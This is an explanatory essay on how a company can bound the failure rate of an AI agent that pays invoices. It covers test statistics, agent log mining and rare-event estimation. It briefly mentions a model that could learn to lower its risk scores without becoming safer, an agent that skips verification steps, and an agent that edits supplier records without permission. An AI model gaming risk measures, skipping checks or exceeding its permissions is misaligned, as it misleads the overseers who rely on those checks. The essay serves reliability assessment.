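The tracker's findings may not hold for newer models. Its latest additions include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. On Li and colleagues' office tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly lower average score than GPT-5.6-sol, but it gave the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, compared with 149 for the earlier model. This is one comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that consistency can improve a great deal even when accuracy does not.

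None of the Princeton scores is a failure probability for a particular job. Rabanser and colleagues explain that such a probability requires a definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a set of operating conditions. They add that a general-purpose agent has none of these, because it may encounter any website, tool or instruction. The invoice agent has a much narrower job, so the company could specify all three in its claim.

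The test is also too small to show whether an agent meets a tolerance of one failure in 1,000 runs. Running each of the 191 tasks five times gives 955 runs, and an agent that just met the tolerance would fail about once. The scores are better suited to choosing between agents and finding weaknesses that the company should test on its own invoices.

### A workflow as a distribution over paths

The Princeton metrics treat each task as a unit. Pal and Bhattacharya examine the sequence of steps within a task and ask how much evidence a company has about each step. They model purchasing as a Markov process, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. Each state records the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice must be checked against a goods receipt, the value of the order, and whether a person or a system acted.

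From the company's log they count how often each state occurred and how often each next step followed it:

P(next step a, given state s) = (times a followed s) / (times s occurred).

These probabilities define a distribution over paths from the first step to the last. Reliability is the total probability of the acceptable paths.

The log contains 1.6 million events, but the number of examples available for each estimate falls quickly as states record more detail. If a state records only the latest activity, there are 42 states. Adding the other details produces 668 states and 3,262 combinations of a state and a next step. States with fewer than 1,000 examples account for 4.6% of events, while combinations with fewer than 1,000 account for 12.5% of transitions. The second figure is the relevant one because an agent has to choose the next step as well as recognise the situation.

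Uncertainty about single steps also adds up over a case. Pal and Bhattacharya measure it in bits, where 2 bits is the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely steps. When their gate let an agent act alone on steps with up to 2 bits of uncertainty, 72.2% of steps qualified, but only 49.6% of cases qualified from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of cases qualified. If a supplier advertises that its agents automate 72% of steps, staff may therefore still have to deal with half of the cases.

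The model was checked against outcomes using a simple simulated agent, built from the earlier 80% of cases and tested on the remaining 50,347. The agent always chose the most common next step. At the 2-bit limit, the model predicted that 67.5% of the agent's unaided steps would match the log, and 63.7% did. The agent completed only 16.1% of cases with every step matching the log and no referral to a person.

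Predictions for whole cases were less accurate. The model multiplied the step probabilities as if they were independent and predicted that, with people handling the referred steps, 40.4% of cases would finish without an unaided mismatch. The actual share was 49.6%, because cases on the routine path tended to stay on it.

These figures measure how well a crude rule imitates past behaviour. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake, since another step might have worked equally well, and a language model would choose differently from the simulated agent. The log also lacks actions that no employee ever took but a language model might, such as cancelling a stranger's gym reservation. The figures therefore don't bound the invoice agent's failure rate. The company can still use them, before it has an agent, to find the steps where past cases offer little guidance and where it should collect more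 test invoices.

### What an agent's own logs reveal

Once an agent is running, the company can study the paths it actually takes. Process mining uses event logs to reconstruct how work is done, and *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. The researchers, most of them at the software company SAP, built a simulated coffee shop in which four agents took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled complaints. In one hour, 18 business practitioners placed orders that produced 371 order-to-cash cases, each running from a customer's order to payment.

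The software recorded every user message, model call, tool use and handover between agents as an event with a case number and a time. Ordinary process-mining tools could then map the agents' behaviour, compare each case with the specified process and group cases that followed the same path.

The comparison exposed steps that the agents had left out. In one case, the order agent did not calculate the total. In another, the barista agent did not estimate the preparation time and then remade an item, a step the specification did not include at that point. Among similar orders, the barista agent estimated the time in 13 cases and not in four. The order was completed either way, so checking only the final drink would not have revealed the omission.

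For an invoice agent, the equivalent would be skipping the check of the bank details. If the log shows that the agent skipped it on 2% of invoices, the company knows where a fraudulent change of account could get through. Measuring skipped checks at that rate also takes far fewer runs than measuring wrong payments.

A company cannot learn from the study how often agents deviate in practice, because Vu and colleagues deliberately caused some of the failures and all four agents used the same model, GPT-4.1. Of the practitioners, 78% named the display of different paths as one of the most valuable insights and 83% reported at least a moderate gain in transparency, but nobody measured whether the method improved their decisions. A company may also be able to see from the logs what an agent skipped but not why, because some models produce no record of their reasoning.

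### When a bound needs an explanation

A company can bound an agent's probability of failure without knowing why the agent fails, even if the agent behaves inconsistently. A fair coin is as inconsistent as a coin can be, but its behaviour over many tosses is easy to bound. The company does need to know why the agent fails if it wants to extend the bound to new conditions.

Suppose the company buys a German subsidiary, whose invoices show twelve hundred euros as 1.200,00. The agent's failure rate may rise sharply if its past errors came from misreading amounts, but the number format may make no difference if they came from suppliers with nearly identical names. The bound from the old invoices would be the same in both cases, so the company cannot use it to tell which to expect. Running the old invoices more times would not help either because, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, repeated attempts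 cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The company already relied on a modest explanation when it reweighted its results by kind of invoice, because the reweighted failure rate is right for a new mix of invoices only if the rate within each kind stays the same.

The company can use logs and repeated runs to look for better explanations, then test them by changing one thing at a time. It could rewrite only the amounts on some old invoices in the German format and see whether the agent makes more mistakes. If it does not, the company has a reason to think the old bound may also hold for German invoices, though these will differ in other ways too. Without an explanation it trusts, the company has to draw a fresh sample of German invoices and compute a new bound.

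## Bounding the failure probability from test runs

To bound its agent's failure probability, the company needs only the number of test runs and the number that ended in a wrong payment. The calculation is simplest when the clerk who judges the runs finds no wrong payments.

### Clean records

If the agent's failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%, since any worse agent would produce one less often than that. With α for the 5%,

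(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to −ln(α)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires:

| Highest tolerable failure probability | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
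| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 115,129 | 149,786 | 230,257 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many runs, but lowering the tolerated failure probability tenfold takes ten times as many.

The invoice claim needs 2,995 clean runs, about three weeks' worth of invoices. If the clerk takes ten minutes to judge each run, judging them all takes about 500 hours. The cost of the runs varies widely. For *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, Bhardwaj (2026) ran 7,605 trials for only 227 dollars, but the tasks were short. He estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 dollars. At that price, the invoice test would cost about 15,000 to 45,000 dollars.

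A stricter finance director might tolerate an average of only one wrong payment a year, or 1 in 50,000. The company would then need about 150,000 clean runs, which would take three years of invoices and 25,000 hours of the clerk's time. An agent that exactly met this tolerance would still make at least one wrong payment in 63% of years.

Requiring zero failures also rejects some good agents. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 2,000 invoices, half the rate the company allows, would complete 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. An agent that makes one in 10,000 would do so 74% of the time. A company that doesn't want to reject such agents has to plan a longer test and allow some failures.

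All these figures are valid only if the runs are independent, the agent does not change during the test, and the invoices are a random sample of those that meet the conditions in the claim. Whether past invoices represent future ones is a separate question.

### Records with failures

If the test contains k failures, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of α:

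Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = α

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which a spreadsheet can compute as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For the company's trial with one failure in 2,000 runs, the equation is

(1 − p)^2,000 + 2,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,999 = 0.05,

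and its solution is 0.00237, or about 2.4 per 1,000.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this limit to approve or reject control software that a supplier delivers as a sealed product. They prefer it to the usual normal approximation, which can give limits that are too low when failures are rare. They publish the number of runs needed to show a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence. The same calculation for the invoice claim gives much larger numbers:

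| Failures in the test | Runs needed for 5% at 90% confidence | Runs needed for 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 77 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 105 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 132 | 7,752 |

A company that plans about 17,000 runs can allow up to ten failures. The agent that fails at half the tolerated rate would then pass 76% of the time instead of 22%.

The test needs many runs when an agent's true failure rate is close to the tolerance. GS and colleagues tested one controller for a simulated car 10,000 times and observed a failure rate of 4.60%. They still rejected it because the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10%, above the tolerance of 5%. Their experiments involved only simulated robots and vehicles, but the formula applies to anything that either fails or succeeds in independent runs.

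Choosing between two similar agents takes many test runs for the same reason. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to recover from a failed step. Running each option 128 times was enough to certify the better one 97.9% of the time when their success rates differed by 40 percentage points, but even 512 runs of each were almost never enough when the rates differed by 6 points.

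The company can also apply the Clopper–Pearson limit to its test of three kinds of invoice, where the weighted failure rate was 0.56 per 1,000. It can compute a separate upper limit for each kind, allowing each a third of the 5% error, and then weight the limits by each kind's share of live invoices. By the union bound, all three limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. The weighted bound is about 1.2 per 1,000, so the 30,000 test runs do not support the claim.

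More than half of that figure comes from routine invoices, which had only two failures in 10,000 runs but make up 90% of the total. Another 20,000 routine runs with the same failure rate would lower the bound to about 0.93 per 1,000. To get a tight bound, the company needs many routine invoices in addition to the difficult ones that show where the agent goes wrong.

After 2,995 clean runs, the payment cap again limits the average loss to 5 dollars per invoice. GS and colleagues instead bound averages with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values:

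average ≤ observed average + range × √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

For the same clean record, this gives 112 dollars per invoice, or 5.6 million dollars a year. It is a poor choice for rare losses because it ignores how often they occur. In one of GS and colleagues' tests, a controller earned an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed minimum was −273.54.

### Fixing the agent and testing again

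Suppose the agent makes six wrong payments in 2,995 runs. The developers study them, add six lines to the agent's instructions and run the same invoices again, this time without a failure. The formula doesn't apply to this second result, because the developers chose their changes to suit these invoices. If the agent tends to confuse suppliers with similar names, it may now handle the six pairs in the test correctly and still confuse all the others.

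Drawing fresh invoices for each attempt solves this problem, but an agent can still pass by luck. An agent whose failure probability is exactly at the tolerance has a 5% chance of a clean record. If the developers' changes achieve nothing and the company tests ten times, the chance of at least one clean record is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the company reported only the last test, it would still claim 95% confidence.

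The company can prevent this by dividing the 5% among the attempts. If it plans for ten, each gets 0.5% and needs 5,296 clean runs. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs 3,688 clean runs, and each later one needs about 693 more than the one before.

Extending a test after a disappointing result causes the same error. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding runs only while early results show that approval is still feasible. A tester using their table might approve the agent after 45 runs with no failures, or otherwise continue to 77 runs and accept one failure, then to 105 and accept two, then to 132 and accept three. Each step alone has a 10% error rate, but an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass at one of the four steps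 about 20% of the time, so the real confidence is about 80% rather than 90%.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the company check the results after every run and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. The standard method, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible failure probabilities. For the invoice agent these could be 1 in 1,000, which is only just tolerable, and 1 in 10,000, which would be comfortably safe. After each run, the company updates the ratio

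R = P(results, if the agent fails 1 in 10,000 runs) / P(results, if it fails 1 in 1,000 runs).

R starts at 1. Each correct run multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each wrong payment divides it by ten. The company approves the agent if R reaches 20.

If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, R does not grow on average. The chance that R ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the test lasts. The company can therefore check R as often as it likes and, if it reaches 20, conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

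This freedom requires some extra runs. An agent that makes no wrong payments passes after 3,327 runs instead of 2,995, and each wrong payment adds about 2,557 more. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will eventually pass, after 4,470 runs on average, whereas the fixed test would reject it 26% of the time. But an agent with half the tolerated rate might never pass, because its failures reduce R faster than its correct runs increase it. To pass such an agent, the company would have to choose a safer rate closer to the tolerance and accept a longer test.

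Bhardwaj uses Wald's method to check whether an agent has got worse after a change. AgentAssay gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict stops a tester from treating weak evidence as approval. If the required success rate is 85%, for example, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, but 180 in 200 are a pass.

In Bhardwaj's main set-up, the sequential test passes an agent when its results are 9.5 times as probable at the acceptable success rate as at the degraded one. It fails the agent when the results are 18 times as probable at the degraded rate as at the acceptable one. These thresholds allow a 10% chance of passing a degraded agent and a 5% chance of failing a sound one. For payments, the company would want to swap these two percentages.

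Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needed 22 trials instead of 100, a saving of 78%. However, every agent in this experiment succeeded in every trial, so each test stopped at the same point and there was no drop in the success rate to detect. With 95% confidence, 22 runs without a failure show only that the failure probability is at most 12.7%. Savings on the invoice claim would be far smaller. Bhardwaj claims a 100% saving for his full system, which reuses recorded runs, but he acknowledges that old recordings cannot show whether a new version has got worse.

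The method also assumes that trials are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Bhardwaj notes that these assumptions can fail with a rented model if the provider returns a stored answer to a repeated request or updates the model during the test. He recommends running trials in random order and finishing before an update is likely.

### Evidence from before the test

None of these methods uses evidence from before the company began testing, such as years of results from an earlier version of the agent or the supplier's good record with other customers. Bayesian methods can use such evidence, but they change what 95% confidence means. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that it then means an assessor who has seen the results considers it 95% probable that the software meets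 the bound, rather than that the method gives a true limit 95% of the time.

To reach such a judgement, the assessor starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the test results. If the prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the invoice claim needs 2,994 clean runs, one fewer than without a prior. If the prior is as favourable as 2,000 earlier clean runs would justify, the company needs only 994 new ones. This reduction comes entirely from the prior, so the company has to be able to defend its choice of prior.

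Few assessors could defend an entire prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao (2022) describe in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, requires only that the assessor state how confident they are that the failure probability is below some ambitious target. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the test.

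For a clean record, it is easy to see which prior is the worst. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the tolerance. The worst case places all of the favourable belief exactly at ε and all of the rest just above b, where an agent is unacceptable but most likely to pass the test. After n clean runs, the lowest possible confidence that the agent meets the tolerance is

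θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

With b at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% takes the following number of clean runs:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An undecided assessor gains nothing over the classical test, but one with good reasons to be 90% confident needs fewer than a third as many runs.

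This advantage is fragile because, as Salako and Zhao find, each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed. If the assessor who started at 90% also rules out failure rates below 1 in 100,000, one wrong payment raises the number of runs needed from 830 to about 5,400. If the assessor allows that the agent might never fail, one wrong payment reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because in the worst case all the favourable belief was that the agent never fails, which the wrong payment disproves.

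The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may be too optimistic for another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the lowest probability that software will complete a given number of future runs without failing. By its formula, with 2,995 clean runs and the same 90% prior confidence, the invoice agent has at least an 89% chance of paying the next 1,000 invoices correctly. The worst case for this claim is an agent with a failure rate of about 0.4 per 1,000 invoices, because an agent with a much higher rate would probably have failed in the test.

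Evidence about one kind of task can also help estimate reliability on another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* groups related tasks, such as programming in Python and in C++, and gives each group a shared prior. Good results on one task raise the reliability estimates for the others in its group, especially those with few tests of their own. The method weights each task by how often it occurs in use and reports the range of overall reliability produced by a range of priors.

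Borrowing evidence across tasks is reasonable only if the tasks are alike. In the invoice test, the agent failed on 0.02% of routine invoices and 2% of invoices with changed bank details. If the company had tested only a few of the second kind, a shared prior could have made the agent look much safer on them than it was. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and it explicitly excludes agents whose tasks affect each other through memory or tools. It applies to the invoice agent only if the company resets the agent and the records it uses before every run.

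### When test runs are not independent

Resetting matters for every bound so far, including the classical ones. If an agent keeps notes between invoices, one wrong note can cause a series of wrong payments. Correct runs can come in series too, so a long clean record may contain less evidence than it seems to.

Salako and Zhao use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz to describe this. It has two quantities: the failure probability x, and the probability λ that a failure follows directly after another failure. If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster, and the chance of n clean runs is

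(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1).

If an agent's failure probability equals the tolerance, the chance of 2,995 clean runs is 5% when the runs are independent. It rises to 22% if half of all failures lead directly to another, and to 74% if nine in ten do. With λ at one half, the company would need almost 6,000 clean runs for the same 95% confidence. If λ is 1, every run has the same outcome, so 2,995 runs provide no more evidence than one.

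An assessor who only suspects such dependence can eventually lose confidence in the agent as clean runs accumulate. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the agent's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with independent runs. It gives a 5% chance to a rate of 1 in 1,000 with independent runs, and another 5% to the same rate with runs that all share one outcome. Its confidence in the 1 in 10,000 rate rises from 90% to almost 93% after about 2,200 clean runs, then starts to fall, reaching 87% after 10,000.

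This happens because even the good agent would probably have failed by then, while the agent with linked runs would still have a clean record. Salako and Zhao derive the general form of this result. They warn that testing is futile for an assessor who starts with too little confidence, and that a record with some failures can give an assessor more confidence than a clean one.

The company can avoid most of this in a test by restoring the same database and starting a new session before each invoice. It should also draw the invoices in random order, not in batches from one supplier. These precautions give it good reason to assume that the test runs are independent, though live runs may still affect each other.

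### Very high reliability

Engineers have argued since the early 1990s that testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that classical methods of estimating reliability would require an impractical amount of testing. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, may need a failure probability of at most one in a billion per ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flights without a failure. That is 3.4 million years of testing, or 3,400 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

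Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures developers find and fix, then extends it to predict future failures. These models cannot make up for the missing tests. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and hope they rarely fail together. If two invoice agents each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same invoice only once in a million. But nobody can assume independence, since both agents may well misread the same badly scanned invoice. Checking the one-in-a-million figure directly would take three million runs.

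Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argued that the most critical reliability requirements lie near or beyond the state of the art, more often because nobody can demonstrate such reliability than because nobody can achieve it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the earlier paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

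Prior evidence does not solve the problem either. A million clean runs would raise the odds that a system's failure rate is one in ten billion runs, rather than one in a billion, by only 0.09%, so the assessor would believe almost exactly what they believed before the test.

These arguments are sound, but few business tasks require failure rates as low as the ones they address. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". A limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices is modest in this sense. That failure rate is a million times the one in the aircraft example, and the company can test for it in weeks. It can tolerate such a high rate because the payment cap limits its losses and it may recover some of the money, whereas nothing similar limits the harm when an aircraft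 crashes.

The aircraft argument does apply to a business when a failure would threaten the business itself. Suppose a single run could corrupt the bank details of every supplier, and the company would accept this once in a hundred years. That is one failure in five million runs, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 15 million runs without a failure, or 300 years of invoices.

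## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The company would accept an agent that corrupts every supplier's bank details once in a hundred years, but it would need 15 million runs without this failure to show that its agent is this safe. An agent that fails this way a hundred times as often would still have a 94% chance of completing a 3,000-run test without doing so. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use language models so much that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release.

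Researchers try to learn about rare failures from fewer test runs by extrapolating from the riskiest test cases, by making failures artificially common, or by splitting a failure into stages and testing each one. The first two methods produce estimates that can be too low by an unknown amount. The third produces an upper bound, but only under an assumption that the tests cannot check.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

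A test run either fails or it doesn't, but every invoice has some probability of causing a failure, even if no run on it has failed yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability and use it to forecast the worst case among many more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the live ones.
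2. Measure the probability p that each query elicits the harmful behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest probability among n live queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of many values roughly follows a Gumbel distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises.

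Suppose the company measures 1,000 invoices. The tenth riskiest has a 10^−9 chance of making the agent overwrite the supplier database, and the riskiest has a 10^−6 chance. Going from the riskiest 1 in 100 invoices to the riskiest 1 in 1,000 therefore shrinks the exponent by a third, from −9 to −6. If this trend continues, the next tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again, to −4, and for a year's 50,000 invoices it is about −3. The company would then forecast that the year's riskiest invoice has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of overwriting the database, although no test invoice had a chance above one in a million.

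The company cares more about the chance of at least one failure in the year, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

They calculate it by drawing the probabilities from the test results and, for the rarest queries, from the fitted line.

Their main experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each and four Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). 72% of them fell within a factor of ten of the true value, so the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000 live ones, 86%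 of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

An error of this size could easily change the company's decision. If the forecast is one database failure in 5 million invoices and the true rate is 50 times higher, the company should expect a failure every two years instead of every hundred.

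Jones and colleagues assume that test and live queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behaviour. They also acknowledge that an estimate from ten scores can vary a lot by chance, and that the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so the forecast has no confidence level and is not a bound.

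Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts from chatbot users that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They trace the error to three causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores affects every model in the same way, though by different amounts. The true tail may also be curved, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the test may happen to lack a risky kind of input, which always lowers the forecast. If one invoice in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 invoices will miss it about 90% of the time, but a year's invoices will contain about five. Fitting the line better would not help, because the test invoices may contain no information about the missing kind.

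Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They train it so that forecasts from small samples match its worst results on large ones. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model guarded a password, but only by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible. A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it this way. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

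### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling, which engineers and financial analysts have long used for rare events, changes the system so that it fails often and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the original agent produces run x, and q(x) the probability that the altered agent does. After k runs of the altered agent,

estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the failed runs.

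Suppose the original agent overwrites the database once in 100,000 runs, and the alteration makes every way of doing so 10,000 times as likely. The altered agent fails in one run out of ten, or about 50 times in 500 runs. Each failure counts as 1/10,000, so the estimated failure rate for the original agent is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or 1 in 100,000. The original agent would have a 99.5% chance of showing no failures in 500 runs.

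In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model by steering it. They record the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to the activations while the model writes. The steering must be strong enough to produce more than a few failures, but not so strong that the original model would hardly ever write them. They therefore search for the best strength, mix in some of the original model's word probabilities, and can switch to the original model partway through an answer.

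They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

An estimate for one request may not apply to a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more dangerous, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, that probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The company would therefore need estimates for many invoices, which it could use in a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues.

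Newer methods can estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's weights to make an event more likely, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their main test, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. However, the models were small, and in most cases the event was that a particular word appeared in at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words). They chose such events because they could calculate the true probability in another way.

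An invoice agent writes far more than 50 tokens. The correction p(x)/q(x) is a product over every token, so small differences compound. If the altered agent is just 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the correction is about 1/21,000. Over a long run, the corrections can vary so much that one or two failures determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering. They give a formula for longer exchanges but did not test it.

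#### Why the result is not an upper bound

Steering may miss some of the ways the agent can fail. Suppose the agent is equally likely to corrupt the database through a bulk update or by restoring an old backup. If steering makes only the bulk update common, the formula is still correct on average, because a backup failure receives an enormous weight on the rare occasions when it appears. But in almost every test no backup failure appears, and the estimate is half the true value. Yang and colleagues explain that testers can't tell from the weights of the failures they have seen whether they have missed others.

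Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often models write insecure code. Reweighting gave accurate estimates for short expressions, which could fail in only one way, but its estimates were sometimes far off for longer functions, which could fail in several ways.

The company could get a valid upper bound by mixing in runs of the unaltered agent. But a failure that the alteration does not make more common would probably appear only in the unaltered runs, so the bound would be no tighter than one based on those runs alone.

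Importance sampling does give a lower bound on the failure probability. An estimate that is never negative and is correct on average will be 20 or more times the true value at most 5% of the time. If the company estimates a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 1 in 200,000. The company can use this bound to reject an agent but not to approve one, however low the estimate.

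#### Other ways to amplify failures

Reichherzer and colleagues combine amplification with extrapolation. They compare a model before and after safety training, reverse the change from training, and continue in that direction until failures are common. They then measure how quickly the failure rate changes and extrapolate back to the trained model. They found that 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and that about 1,000 judged runs were enough to estimate failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. The method requires access to both versions of the model and assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes at a steady pace between them.

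Other methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that takes more samples from partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, which splits a rare event into increasingly severe levels. If one case in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the cases at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the sixth is one in a million, although no single step is rare. For the invoice agent, severity could be the number of supplier records it changes without permission.

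Subset simulation suits companies that rent their model, because it only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate the probability of excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often such answers occur in live use. *SCARCE* (2026) applies the same idea to attempts to make a model break its safety rules. It also limits how far the running estimate can rise by chance, but an approver needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

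### Testing a failure stage by stage

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the assumption that the agent can only cause the harm by passing several stages in a fixed order. To corrupt the supplier database, for example, it might have to open the database for editing, select all suppliers instead of one, enter new bank details and confirm a warning. Each stage is tested separately. Testers prepare a situation at the start of the stage, place the agent in it and record whether it passes. Passing is the harmful result, so a "clean sheet" is a test record with no passes.

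Their example uses a 2024 evaluation of dangerous capabilities, in which Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. At 97.5% confidence, these 40 failures are compatible with a chance of passing as high as 8.8% at every stage, since (1 − 0.088)^40 is about 0.025. The chance of passing all four stages is then at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Other combinations of stage probabilities that fit the results give a smaller product. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have lowered the limit only to 8.8%.

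#### What a failed attempt erases

To turn this into a limit for live use, the company has to know how many attempts the agent will make and what the company loses when one fails. An attempt is one try at one stage, so passing all four stages takes at least four attempts.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass four stages in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could begin, so by the union bound

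P(harm within B attempts) ≤ (B − 3) / 16,600.

This stays below 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts. The formula slightly overestimates the risk, because a new streak can only begin after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the limit to 185 attempts with a computer-assisted calculation that accounts for this.

If the agent keeps every stage it has passed, the four successes no longer have to be consecutive. A streak of four can fit in only seven places in ten attempts, but there are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten succeed, so the same test results support the 1-in-100 limit for only 10 attempts. Keeping partial progress also makes a large difference. If the agent restarts from the halfway point once it has passed two stages, the general formula gives 20 attempts.

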